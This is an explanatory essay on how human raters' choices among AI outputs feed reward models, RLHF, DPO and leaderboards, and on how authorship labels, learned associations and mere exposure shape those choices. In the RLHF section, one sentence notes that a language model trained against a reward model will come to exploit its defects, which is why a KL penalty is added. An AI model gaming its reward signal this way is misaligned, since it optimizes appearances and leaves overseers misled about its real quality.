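# How learned associations and context shape human raters' preferences among AI outputs

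## What a rater's preference is and how it is used

Companies and researchers that build AI systems ask people (raters) to compare or score the text and images (outputs) those systems produce. Developers train new models on the answers, known as preference data, and also use such answers to rank finished models. A rater may be a paid annotator, a study participant, or a chatbot user who is shown two replies and clicks on the better one.

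*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" as an illustration. One answer is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a rule of thumb in bold and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. If a rater reads both and clicks on the second, the database gains one row containing the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice.

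The database stores the same row whatever the rater's reason for choosing the second answer. She may have judged that it contains more useful advice, which is true, since the first leaves out morning light and what to do when lying awake. She may have skimmed both and taken the second answer's headings and length as signs of care. It may look like the answers she usually gets from a chatbot she trusts. Or she may have had no preference and clicked only because the task would not let her move on otherwise.

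### Choosing and scoring

Raters mostly answer in one of two formats. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. In a rating, the rater scores a single output, say from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Other formats combine the two. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version from early work at Anthropic that has no midpoint for a tie. Developers usually keep only the winner and discard the strength of the preference. Meta's team kept it for Llama 2, where a pair scored 5 and 2 counted for more than a pair scored 4 and 3, then dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

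OpenAI's InstructGPT project, a model for much later work, used both formats. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking provides many pairwise choices at once, six from four answers and 36 from nine. For evaluation, the contractors also scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or violent content.

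Most training data consists of choices between answers. Unlike ratings, choices do not require raters to agree on what a 4 means. Telling which of two answers is better is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out, so people can supervise work they could not do themselves. But a choice only compares the two answers. Both may be wrong, and the data does not show whether the preferred one was right or only less wrong. The two answers may also be very similar. Lambert reproduces a pair with nearly the same content that ChatGPT once offered him in ordinary use.

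### From choices to scores

To get from a pile of choices to a number for each output, developers usually turn to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a hidden score and makes the chance that a rater picks A over B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

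The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap between scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, because only the gap matters. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

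Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. It therefore can't represent circular preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model also places all raters on one common scale. Suppose 73 out of 100 raters pick the long answer about sleep. Each rater might pick it roughly three times in four, or 73 might always prefer long answers while the other 27 always dislike them. The model returns a gap of 1 in both cases because the pooled choices are identical.

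### Training a model on the choices

Training requires a score for any answer to any prompt, including answers that no rater has seen, so developers build a reward model to provide one. Ouyang and colleagues started from a language model that they had already trained on example answers and replaced the final layer, which produces words, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained this model on pairs of answers from the contractors' rankings. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the model more to correct the error.

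To test how well reward models predict raters' choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Both rates are close to the 72.6% rate at which the raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other. Two screened and instructed raters therefore disagreed about the same pair of outputs more than a quarter of the time, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they were careless or wanted different things.

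The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole sequence, from collecting choices to this adjustment, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, though, and it acquires defects of its own, which a language model under this kind of pressure will come to exploit. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, and the language model trains on

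reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

The average of that logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty. The number β sets how strong it is. If an answer has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward.

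This trade-off has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. The ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. This formula can magnify small preferences. Suppose two answers are equally probable under the starting model, but raters slightly prefer one, so its reward is 0.1 higher. Raters would choose that answer 52.5% of the time. The ideal model would produce it 2.7 times as often as the other with β at 0.1, and about 148 times as often with β at 0.02. These values of β are only illustrations and real training stops short of the ideal, but a slight preference that many raters share can still become a strong tendency in the model.

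*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranged the same solution to express the reward in terms of the ideal model. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the probability ratio above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between their scores. The resulting loss contains the language model, a frozen copy of its starting point and the raters' choices. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the same ratio in the frozen copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and the frozen copy serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. DPO is much simpler to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative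 for models whose weights are public. It depends on raters' choices as much as the method with a separate reward model does.

Training today involves more than these two methods. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers increasingly reward the model for being correct. Lambert says preference training is mainly for the style of language and for subtler likes and dislikes that are hard to quantify. Raters' choices therefore have the most influence in areas where they are hardest to check.

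### Leaderboards and AI judges

Raters' preferences are also used to rank finished models. On Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Each vote counts as a win, loss or draw towards the models' scores. The site first calculated these scores with the Elo system from chess, then switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, a change that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) credits with steadier ratings and precise confidence intervals. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

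In August 2026, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, Arena's text leaderboard drew on more than 7.9 million votes across 394 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1508 points, and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.6 Sol, was eighteenth with 1482. If the points follow the chess convention, in which a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, a lead of 26 means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 54% of the time, leaving ties aside. The two models would be level if fewer than four in a hundred of those votes went the other way, so a mild taste for some feature of the leader's answers, whatever its source, would be enough to produce the gap.

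Human judgement is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs around $500,000, and he notes that many teams new to the work skip human data altogether. They use an existing reward model or an AI judge, which is a language model that reads the prompt and the outputs and judges them in place of a rater. A related method, Constitutional AI, has a model criticise and revise its own answers against a list of written principles, then trains on the results. Lambert says it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. Human raters still have an indirect influence when an AI is the judge, because the judge has usually gone through preference training itself.

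### What all of this takes for granted

Every use described so far treats the click as a measurement. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind this: the rater has a preference about the output, the task captures it, and pooling answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the third assumption because people with different values may disagree for good reason. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two. They accept that these hold reasonably well when raters understand the quality in question in the same way, have settled views about it and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions. In other cases the assumptions are less reliable, and some clicks may not record a preference at all.

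Even in a careful project like InstructGPT, a rater's choice can depend on much besides the outputs. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. OpenAI asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed these instructions faithfully could have chosen one answer to a risky request in the first phase and the other answer in the second. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

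The rater with the two answers about sleep is in the same position. Her choice depends partly on properties anyone can see in the answers, such as their advice, length and layout. It may also depend on what she has learned to associate with answers that look like that, what she believes about who or what wrote them, and how the question was presented to her. How much does each of these contribute? Which of her associations are mistakes, and which are part of what she values in an answer?

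## Qualities of the output and associations of the rater

A rating can reflect both the formal qualities of the output and the learned associations of the rater. A formal quality is a property that someone with the right knowledge could identify from the output alone, such as its wording, length, structure, colour or correctness. Two answers that match word for word have the same formal qualities, whoever wrote them and whoever is reading. A rater may not know enough to notice that a claim about caffeine is false, but its falsity is still a formal quality of the output. A learned association is a link that the rater has acquired through experience between a feature or label and a feeling, belief or value. Two people with different pasts can therefore bring different associations to the same answer.

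Most judgements involve both the qualities of the output and the associations of the rater. The headings in the longer answer about sleep are a formal quality, and the rater's idea that headings are a sign of care is an association. Context can also prompt associations, as when a line under the answer names a doctor as its author. An experiment that changes only that line does not change what the rater associates with headings.

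### Fechner's orange

Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and philosopher who helped found experimental psychology, made a similar distinction in an 1866 article. He separated the direct factors in an aesthetic response, which are the object's size, shape and colour, from the associative factors, which are whatever the observer's memory adds. He later worked the article into his *Vorschule der Aesthetik* (1876). *Fechner (1866): The Aesthetic Association Principle* (Ortlieb, Kügel and Carbon, 2020) contains the first published English translation of the article.

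Fechner asks why people would rather look at an orange than at a varnished wooden ball of the same size and colour, even though the ball is rounder and people generally prefer smooth surfaces to rough ones. His answer is that the viewer knows it is an orange, and memory adds its smell, its taste, the tree it grew on and, for a German of Fechner's day, Italy. He compares this "mental colour" to a transparent glaze over a painted ground. The viewer sees a single colour and can't tell by looking how much of it is glaze. If he is right, asking raters why they liked an answer is a poor way to find out, because an association will feel to them like a property of the answer.

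Fechner's example of the red cheek comes closer to an experiment, because the colour stays the same. People liked red on a young face and disliked it on a nose or a hand, where it made them think of drink or scrubbing. Fechner argues that if red noses had always gone with health and temperance, people would find them attractive. Some associations were his own. As a child he liked the name Kunigunde until he met a disagreeable girl who had it.

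Fechner thought association explained only part of why things please us. A grey, misshapen orange would bring back the same memories as a normal one and still look unpleasant, and nobody finds a vanilla pod handsome because of what it brings to mind. He also held that direct and associated impressions together produce more pleasure than the sum of their separate effects. His evidence consists of thought experiments and anecdotes, which make it plausible that both kinds of factor matter but don't measure either.

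### What the viewer takes the object to be

In Fechner's account, a viewer sees a round yellow thing and adds memories to it. The American philosopher Kendall Walton made the stronger claim in "Categories of Art" (1970) that the kind of thing a viewer takes a work to be affects which qualities she sees in it at all. He called a feature standard for a category if it helps to place a work in that category, variable if members differ in it freely, and contra-standard if it tends to disqualify a work from the category. For paintings, flatness is standard, the choice of colours is variable, and a block of wood sticking out of the canvas would be contra-standard.

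Walton then imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs that all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but differ in how their surfaces bulge and fold. That society would count Picasso's own canvas as a completely flat guernica. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reproduces, Walton suggests that the same canvas his readers find violent and dynamic would strike these people as cold or lifeless, or perhaps just dull. They would take the colours and shapes for granted and notice the flatness, while museum visitors elsewhere do the opposite.

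Something similar could happen with text. A reader who thinks a chatbot wrote an answer may pay little attention to its headings and bulleted lists, which are standard in chatbot replies. The same layout would be contra-standard in a letter from a friend and might well seem cold. Walton's original article was cautious about literature, because the qualities of a poem are not exactly seen or heard. He later accepted in *Aesthetic Properties* that a text can strike a reader as witty or awkward much as a song strikes a listener as serene, and that a reader can experience a text as a detective story or a romantic comedy while reading it.

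People learn these categories through exposure to other works and, after enough of it, apply them without thinking. Walton holds that some categories are correct for a work, that its history helps determine which ones, and that the work has the qualities it appears to have when someone perceives it correctly. One mistake he mentions is taking computer-generated music in the style of Brahms for Brahms. On his account, a listener who discovers this mistake has learned something that may bear on how she should hear the piece, so her response could change for that reason rather than from prejudice against computers.

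Arthur Danto, another American philosopher, considered objects with no visible differences between them. Danto (1974), in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace*, describes a blank canvas that an artist exhibits as "Untitled" and an identical canvas still waiting to be painted. A critic can complain that the exhibited canvas is empty, but calling the other one empty only means that nobody has started on it. Danto also imagines spinning paint in a centrifuge and letting it splatter on a canvas, where by sheer chance it matches Rembrandt's *The Polish Rider*. He thinks the Rembrandt is deep and searching but the splatter is neither, because something with that history is not the right sort of thing to have a meaning.

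Danto's example gives a reason to think that an output's origin can matter to a sensible viewer even when looking at the output can't reveal it. But his conclusion is about what the objects are, not how people would feel looking at them, and a viewer who knew the whole story might still love looking at the splatter. The splatter was also a fluke, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from a model that learned from human writing and is responding to a prompt.

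### The formalist reply

Formalists hold that a work's aesthetic qualities depend only on what can be seen or heard in it. The British critics Clive Bell and Roger Fry defended this view early in the twentieth century, but Fechner had already argued with someone who held a version of it. On holiday in the Harz mountains, he had noticed a single red roof among miles of forest. He thought the view owed its appeal to the roof, which brought to mind people living in the woods, and that a red spot of the same size on a green wall would not have the same romance. His opponent answered that the aesthetic impression consisted of relations between colours and shapes, and that anything memory added was not part of it. Fechner replied that colours and shapes without their meaning are only a skeleton. If they were all that counted, he argued, a rugged grey rock would make the same impression as a ruin.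 That is a good reply if the question is what people enjoy about the view, but his opponent could still say that they enjoy something besides its aesthetic qualities.

The philosopher Nick Zangwill has defended a more cautious version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Formalism* contrasts his moderate formalism with anti-formalism and with extreme formalism, which makes every aesthetic quality a formal one. Zangwill concedes that Walton's arguments defeat the extreme view. He maintains that all works with aesthetic qualities have some formal ones, and that some works also have aesthetic qualities that depend partly on their history. For example, the balance of colours in a picture might be a formal quality, while its wit as a parody would depend on what it parodied. *A Critique of Moderate Formalism* (2013) replies that Zangwill never proved that context is irrelevant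 to the aesthetic qualities of any work, so anti-formalism remains possible.

Experiments on raters can measure whether an author's name sways people's judgements, and by how much, but they can't settle this dispute. A formalist can accept that the name has an effect and treat it as a fault in the people.

### Separating the two effects

Fechner had to compare an orange with a ball. A researcher who works with text can show exactly the same words to two groups of raters under different authors' names, and can also show different texts under the same name. With two texts and two labels there are four conditions, and she assigns raters to them at random. Suppose these are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

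| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Text B | 4.5 | 3.9 |

Text A scores 0.5 higher than text B under either label (the text effect), and either text scores 0.6 higher with the human label than with the AI label (the label effect). Because the label effect is larger, text B labelled human scores higher than text A labelled AI, 4.5 to 4.4, even though A scores higher when both texts have the same label.

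Suppose that a model really did write A and a person wrote B, and that the researcher used only true labels. She would find B ahead by 0.1 and might conclude that the person writes slightly better than the model. But she would get the same gap if the texts were equally good and the label effect were 0.1, or if the text effect were 2.0 and the label effect 2.1. Reversed labels, which present the AI text as human and the human text as AI, resolve the ambiguity. Under them A leads by 5.0 to 3.9, or 1.1. The label works against A in the first comparison and for it in the second:

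text effect − label effect = −0.1

text effect + label effect = 1.1

Adding the two equations gives 1.0, which is twice the text effect, so the text effect is 0.5 and the label effect is 0.6. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) made the same pair of comparisons with real passages. People chose the AI version 47.8% of the time when the labels were true and 61.5% of the time when they were reversed.

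This calculation assumes that the label affects both texts equally. Fechner believed that direct and associated impressions strengthen each other, which is a reason to check that assumption. If text B labelled AI scored 4.3 instead of 3.9, the label effect would be 0.6 for A and only 0.2 for B. The two equations would then give a text effect of 0.3 and a label effect of 0.4. Both figures are correct averages, but only the full table would show that the label effect is not 0.4 for either text and the text effect is not 0.3 under either label.

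Even with the full table, the text effect reflects both the text's formal quality and any associations the text triggers. Raters may have preferred A because its headings reminded them of answers that had helped them before. The design separates the effect of the text from that of the label, but it doesn't separate these associations from formal quality.

### What a label effect proves

Spelled out, the argument from a label effect runs as follows:

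1. Two groups of raters judge the same output.
2. The groups differ only in whom the researcher names as its author.
3. Their average judgements differ by more than chance would explain.
4. If judgements depended on the output alone, both groups would give the same output the same average judgement, apart from chance.

It follows that the judgements do not depend on the output alone. The argument is valid, and random assignment gives good support to the second premise. It is less certain what the author's name conveys. A famous novelist's name suggests that the writer is talented as well as human, and some raters may guess the study's purpose and give the answer they think the researcher wants. The conclusion holds in both cases, because something besides the output still affected the ratings. But the study would no longer show that raters care whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

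To test whether the output affects the scores, a researcher has to change the text while keeping the label the same. In the table, this moves the scores by 0.5, so the output does have an effect. The label effect of 0.6 doesn't show that labels matter more than texts in general, because the size of the text effect depends on which texts the researcher chose. If she replaced B with a page of gibberish that scored 1.5 under the human label, the text effect under that label would rise to 3.5. The average label effect also doesn't show how many people the label affects. Every rater might take off 0.6 for AI authorship, or 30% of them might take off two points while the rest ignore the label.

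The argument also does not establish whether any of the raters made an error, which would require a further premise about what their judgement should depend on.

### Three roles for an association

An association can be an irrelevant influence on a judgement, evidence about a quality the rater can't observe, or part of what she values. Fechner didn't sort his examples this way, but they include all three kinds. He associated the name Kunigunde with a girl who had it, which was irrelevant to the merits of the name. A red cheek was attractive as a sign of health, which can't be seen directly. Fechner also says that real diamonds and a real nightingale's song make a far better impression than any imitation, even one good enough to deceive, which suggests that people value their being real.

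A useful test is to imagine giving the rater the facts she lacks. If she treats an association as evidence of some quality, it should stop affecting her rating once she has checked that quality directly. It will still affect her rating if it is part of what she values. An irrelevant influence may also persist, but she would not want to defend it once she noticed it.

Suppose a rater sees two copies of an answer about whether a patient can combine ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug, one labelled as a doctor's and the other as an AI's. A patient who can't check the answer has good reason to give weight to the doctor's name. But once a pharmacist has verified every sentence, the name adds no information about accuracy, and a rater who still gives the AI-labelled copy a lower accuracy score is making a mistake. She might reasonably prefer to consult the doctor because a doctor will answer for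 the advice and see her again if it goes wrong, but that preference doesn't belong in an accuracy score. Raters can also rely on poor evidence, such as a confident tone when confident answers are wrong as often as hesitant ones.

Suppose a widow receives a condolence letter from a friend and later learns that a chatbot wrote it and the friend only signed it. The words are as kind as before, but she had valued the letter because she believed her friend had sat down and thought about her husband. It would be odd to call her reaction a bias. Now suppose a company asks a paid annotator which of two draft condolence letters is better phrased, so that customers can adapt it. Who produced each draft shouldn't matter for that purpose, so a preference for the one labeled as human-written would be an irrelevant influence. Both women may associate human authorship with sincerity in the same way, but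 the association is relevant only to the widow's judgment, because the annotator is judging only the phrasing.

The roles are harder to separate with a painting. A collector might admire a canvas and then learn that it was made with an image generator and a printer. She may have taken the steady brushwork as evidence of skill and now withdraw that inference. She may also care about owning something that a person struggled to make, which this canvas can never be, or she may be annoyed with AI companies at the time. On Walton's account, the picture may now look different to her because she sees it as a different kind of thing, and smooth areas that had seemed restrained now seem standard for that kind. A moderate formalist would add that at least the balance of its colours has not changed. Any of these explanations would lead to a lower rating, and the collector may not know which one is correct.

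### Why "easy to read" is a hard case

Some qualities of an output, such as ease of reading, depend on both the output and the rater. A pharmacist reads "contraindicated with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors" without a pause, while most patients will stop at nearly every word. The words are the same for both, so ease of reading is not a formal quality. But it also depends on the wording, since a plain English version would be easier for the patient. Sentence length and syllables per word are formal qualities, and a readability formula that combines them gives the same result whoever is reading. At best, that result predicts how easy the text would be for some typical reader.

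Suppose the pharmacist needs ten seconds to read either version, while the patient needs forty for the technical one and twelve for the plain one. The rewrite saves the patient 28 seconds and the pharmacist none. Because the effect of changing the text depends on who is reading it, no fixed share of the patient's difficulty can be attributed to the text. Ease of reading also differs from the associations Fechner described, such as a viewer's pleasant memories of Italy. The pharmacist's past reading has made the term quicker to take in without bringing anything pleasant to mind.

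Ease of reading can also play any of the three roles. A patient needs an answer she can follow, so ease is part of what makes the answer good for her. Clear prose may also be some evidence that the writer understood the subject. But if a wrong dose seems more believable because the sentence reads smoothly, ease is an irrelevant and possibly dangerous influence. Research on processing fluency (the ease with which someone perceives or understands something) investigates this effect, among other things. What is easy for the annotator may also differ from what is easy for the user. Someone who has read several hundred chatbot replies for pay may get through headings and bullet points faster than someone trying a chatbot for the first time. If she votes for the answer she found easier, her reading history affects how the model writes for the new user.

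## Familiarity, mere exposure and ease of reading

Practice with chatbot replies may make raters like them more as well as read them faster. The mere-exposure effect is a rise in liking that comes from repeated encounters alone. Fechner's viewer likes the orange because it brings back pleasant memories, but mere exposure would require only that she had seen it before. If the effect extends to chatbot answers, raters could favour a style because they see it often, and developers who train on their choices would make that style even more common.

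### Zajonc's experiments

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, by the American social psychologist Robert Zajonc (1968), begins with correlations between how common things are and how much people like them. Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable", and in 126 pairs the word most students preferred was also the more common one in print. Students' liking for seven vegetables also closely matched how many tons of each farms had grown. But the cause could run in either direction. Zajonc gives the example of roses, which people may like because there are so many, or which growers may plant in such numbers because people like them.

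Zajonc therefore controlled the exposure himself. In his first experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce seven-letter nonsense words that he passed off as Turkish. Each person saw two of the words 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice and two once, for about two seconds at a time. He then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good. They also rated two words they had never seen. He rotated the words between groups so that each word was tested at every number of exposures. All 12 words got better average ratings from people who had seen them 5, 10 or 25 times than from people who had seen them twice, once or never. If exposure made no difference, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 4,000.

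Practice also makes a word easier to say, which could explain the result. Zajonc asked another 22 people how easy the words were to pronounce, and the easier words tended to have better ratings (a correlation of 0.46). He then replaced the words with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at and could not pronounce. The effect appeared for 11 of the 12 characters, and for 9 of 12 yearbook photographs of men. Ease of pronunciation may have contributed to the effect for words, but the effect can occur without it.

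Only the participants who saw the photographs said how much they might like what they saw. The others guessed at a meaning, and Zajonc assumed that asking them about liking would have produced the same results.

Average ratings of the words and characters rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two added about as much as going from ten to twenty. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. Ten more encounters with a word raise the natural logarithm of the total by 2.4 for someone who has met it once, but by only 0.01 for someone who has met it a thousand times.

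### How large the effect is and when it reverses

In 1989 the psychologist Robert Bornstein pooled two decades of experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and favourable ratings, which means exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, a dissertation at Duke University, cites more recent estimates of 0.22 standard deviations for Chinese characters and 0.41 for polygons. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated item would be rated above a comparable new one about 56% of the time for characters and 61% for polygons. Reward models can learn a preference of that size, and training can magnify it.

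More repetition doesn't always mean more liking. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises and then falls. They describe this with a positive slope and a negative quadratic term:

liking = a + b × exposures − c × exposures²

The curve peaks at b/(2c) exposures. With invented values of 0.1 for b and 0.005 for c, liking would rise by half a point over the first ten exposures and fall by the same amount over the next ten. Zajonc's logarithmic curve rises more and more slowly but never falls. Montoya and colleagues found the rise and fall for every kind of visual material but not for sounds, so there is no universal number of repetitions after which people tire of something.

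### Why repetition might please people

The best-known explanation, from Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman, is based on processing fluency. People process something more easily when they have encountered it before. This ease feels slightly pleasant, perhaps because it is a sign that they have understood the thing or that it is familiar and therefore safe. They notice the pleasant feeling but not its source, so when asked how much they like the thing, they treat the feeling as their reaction to it and give a higher rating. If they realise that the ease has some other source, they can discount it.

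On this account, repetition is only one way to make something easy to take in. Sharper contrast between a figure and its background should also make people like the figure more, even when they are seeing it for the first time. The three psychologists found this effect in experiments published in 1998. Zajonc's easily pronounced words fit the same pattern. For raters, these other sources of ease matter more than repetition, because raters can find an answer easy to read the first time they see it.

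The account also implies that the effect should be strongest when people don't know they have seen the item, since they then have no reason to discount the feeling. Bornstein's meta-analysis was consistent with this. *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992) tested the idea directly and found larger effects for images that people had seen too briefly to recognise.

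Zajonc instead suggested that anything new provokes a little fear or uncertainty, which fades if nothing bad happens. To test this, he measured people's skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while they looked at the nonsense words. Their responses shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. New words were therefore more arousing than old ones, but arousal can come from interest as well as fear. Fading fear also doesn't explain why people prefer a high-contrast figure the first time they see it.

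Neither explanation easily accounts for the fall in liking. A tenth viewing should be at least as easy to process as a fifth, and no more frightening. Daniel Berlyne's two-factor theory adds boredom. People like a thing more as they get used to it and less as they tire of it, and eventually the second effect becomes stronger. A defender of the fluency account could reply that after many viewings people know the thing feels easy because they have seen it so often, and so they don't take that ease as a reason to like it.

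Mentally rehearsing an item between viewings may also increase liking for it. In six experiments with letters, pronounceable non-words and abstract images, *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports larger gains in liking when participants rehearsed the items, and argues that fluency plus a mistake about its source cannot explain these gains. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing model adequately accounts for the evidence. Fluency is plausibly part of the explanation, but researchers can't assume that people will like a text more because it is easier to read.

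### Faces and paintings

Some careful attempts to produce the mere-exposure effect have failed. In *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) tested whether repetition would make older people like a face more. They hoped to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and fellow residents before they moved. In each of four online experiments, 92 to 96 participants saw 24 neutral faces for between a tenth of a second and a full second. Three experiments repeated each face three, five or seven times, and the fourth showed it once or three times. Participants then rated those faces and 24 new ones from 1 to 5 for how much they would like the person.

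Repetition made no detectable difference in either age group. An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is absent, so Chow and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The ratings were between 16 and 79 times more probable if repetition had no effect than if it had an effect of the size researchers conventionally assume. Participants did prefer younger faces to older ones, so the ratings weren't just noise.

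Most participants noticed that the faces repeated, so they may have discounted the feeling of ease. But Chow and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found the effect in older people who recognised the items. Those ageing studies were small, with 27 participants at most. Chow and colleagues also consider whether the effect has shrunk since its discovery, as some other psychological effects have. Smith suspects that researchers have left null results unpublished, which would make the published averages too high.

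Results for paintings depend heavily on the method. Cutting (2003) paired 66 Impressionist works from the painter Gustave Caillebotte's collection with 66 similar works by the same artists. He and an assistant counted each painting's appearances in Cornell University's library books, 4,232 in all, to estimate how often people might have seen it. When 166 students chose the painting they liked better in each pair, they picked the more often reproduced one 59% of the time. The preference was stronger in pairs with a larger difference in the logarithm of appearances (a correlation of 0.54). Students said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, and recognition did not predict their preferences.

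Adults may prefer the more reproduced paintings because publishers reproduce better paintings more often. Cutting found that children's preferences did not follow the number of reproductions. One would expect this if adults had picked up their taste through exposure, but also if children can't yet tell which paintings are better. A classroom experiment gives stronger evidence about cause. Over a semester, Cutting showed students the less reproduced paintings for a few seconds at a time, without comment, and their preference for the more reproduced ones weakened.

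In 2013, Aaron Meskin and colleagues repeated this kind of exposure with pictures they considered bad, by the popular American painter Thomas Kinkade. Smith recounts in her dissertation that students liked these paintings less after seeing them more often. Three of the researchers had chosen the pictures using their own artistic judgement, so the experiment has no independent measure of badness, but it does show that exposure can lower liking. One explanation is that people may notice more of a picture's faults when they look again. Raters could similarly find an answer thoughtful on a first reading and empty on a second.

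In Smith's first experiment, 87 people saw half of a set of 64 abstract paintings three times each and then rated all 64 from 1 to 5. Repeated and new paintings both averaged 2.85. People did not respond reliably faster to the repeated ones, so three viewings may not have made the paintings much easier to take in. The result is therefore weak evidence against the fluency account, but it is still evidence that three brief viewings do little to increase liking.

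A second experiment used the 20 paintings that had gained most from repetition in the first, which should have made an effect easier to find. Average liking again stayed level, at 2.98 for new paintings and 2.97 for repeated ones. Another group rated how much each painting moved them, and repetition lowered the average from 3.19 to 2.96. Repetition can apparently make a painting less moving without making it less likeable. When 36 students rated Chinese characters for beauty, five repetitions raised the average from 3.38 to 3.44, but in a group that size the difference could be due to chance.

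### Liking, believing and attributing

Repetition can affect belief as well as liking. People are more inclined to believe a plausible statement they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, tested whether this extends to pictures. They showed participants real photographs and AI-generated images, then mixed some of these with new ones and asked whether each depicted a real object or event. Participants judged the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether real or AI-generated. The effect was consistent across categories of image, so it is unlikely that a few unusual pictures produced it.

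Zajonc showed in 1968 that repeated exposure increases liking for photographs and characters. Grinfeld and colleagues added evidence about belief. Tel Aviv University, in *Seeing Is Believing?*, presents their finding as the first demonstration of the mere-exposure effect for images, which is incorrect if the term refers to liking. The university also reports that the effect was stronger among people who generally found images less credible, and suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition. They may also have had more room to move up the scale because their ratings started lower.

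Whether an image shows something real also differs from whether a person made it, since an AI can generate a picture of the real Eiffel Tower. Smith asked people directly about authorship, using AI-generated paintings in a surrealist style. In a pilot study, people who had seen a picture repeatedly were more likely to attribute it to a human artist, but the effect did not appear when she reran the experiment with a large sample. There is therefore little reason at present to think that familiarity alone makes people mistake AI work for human work.

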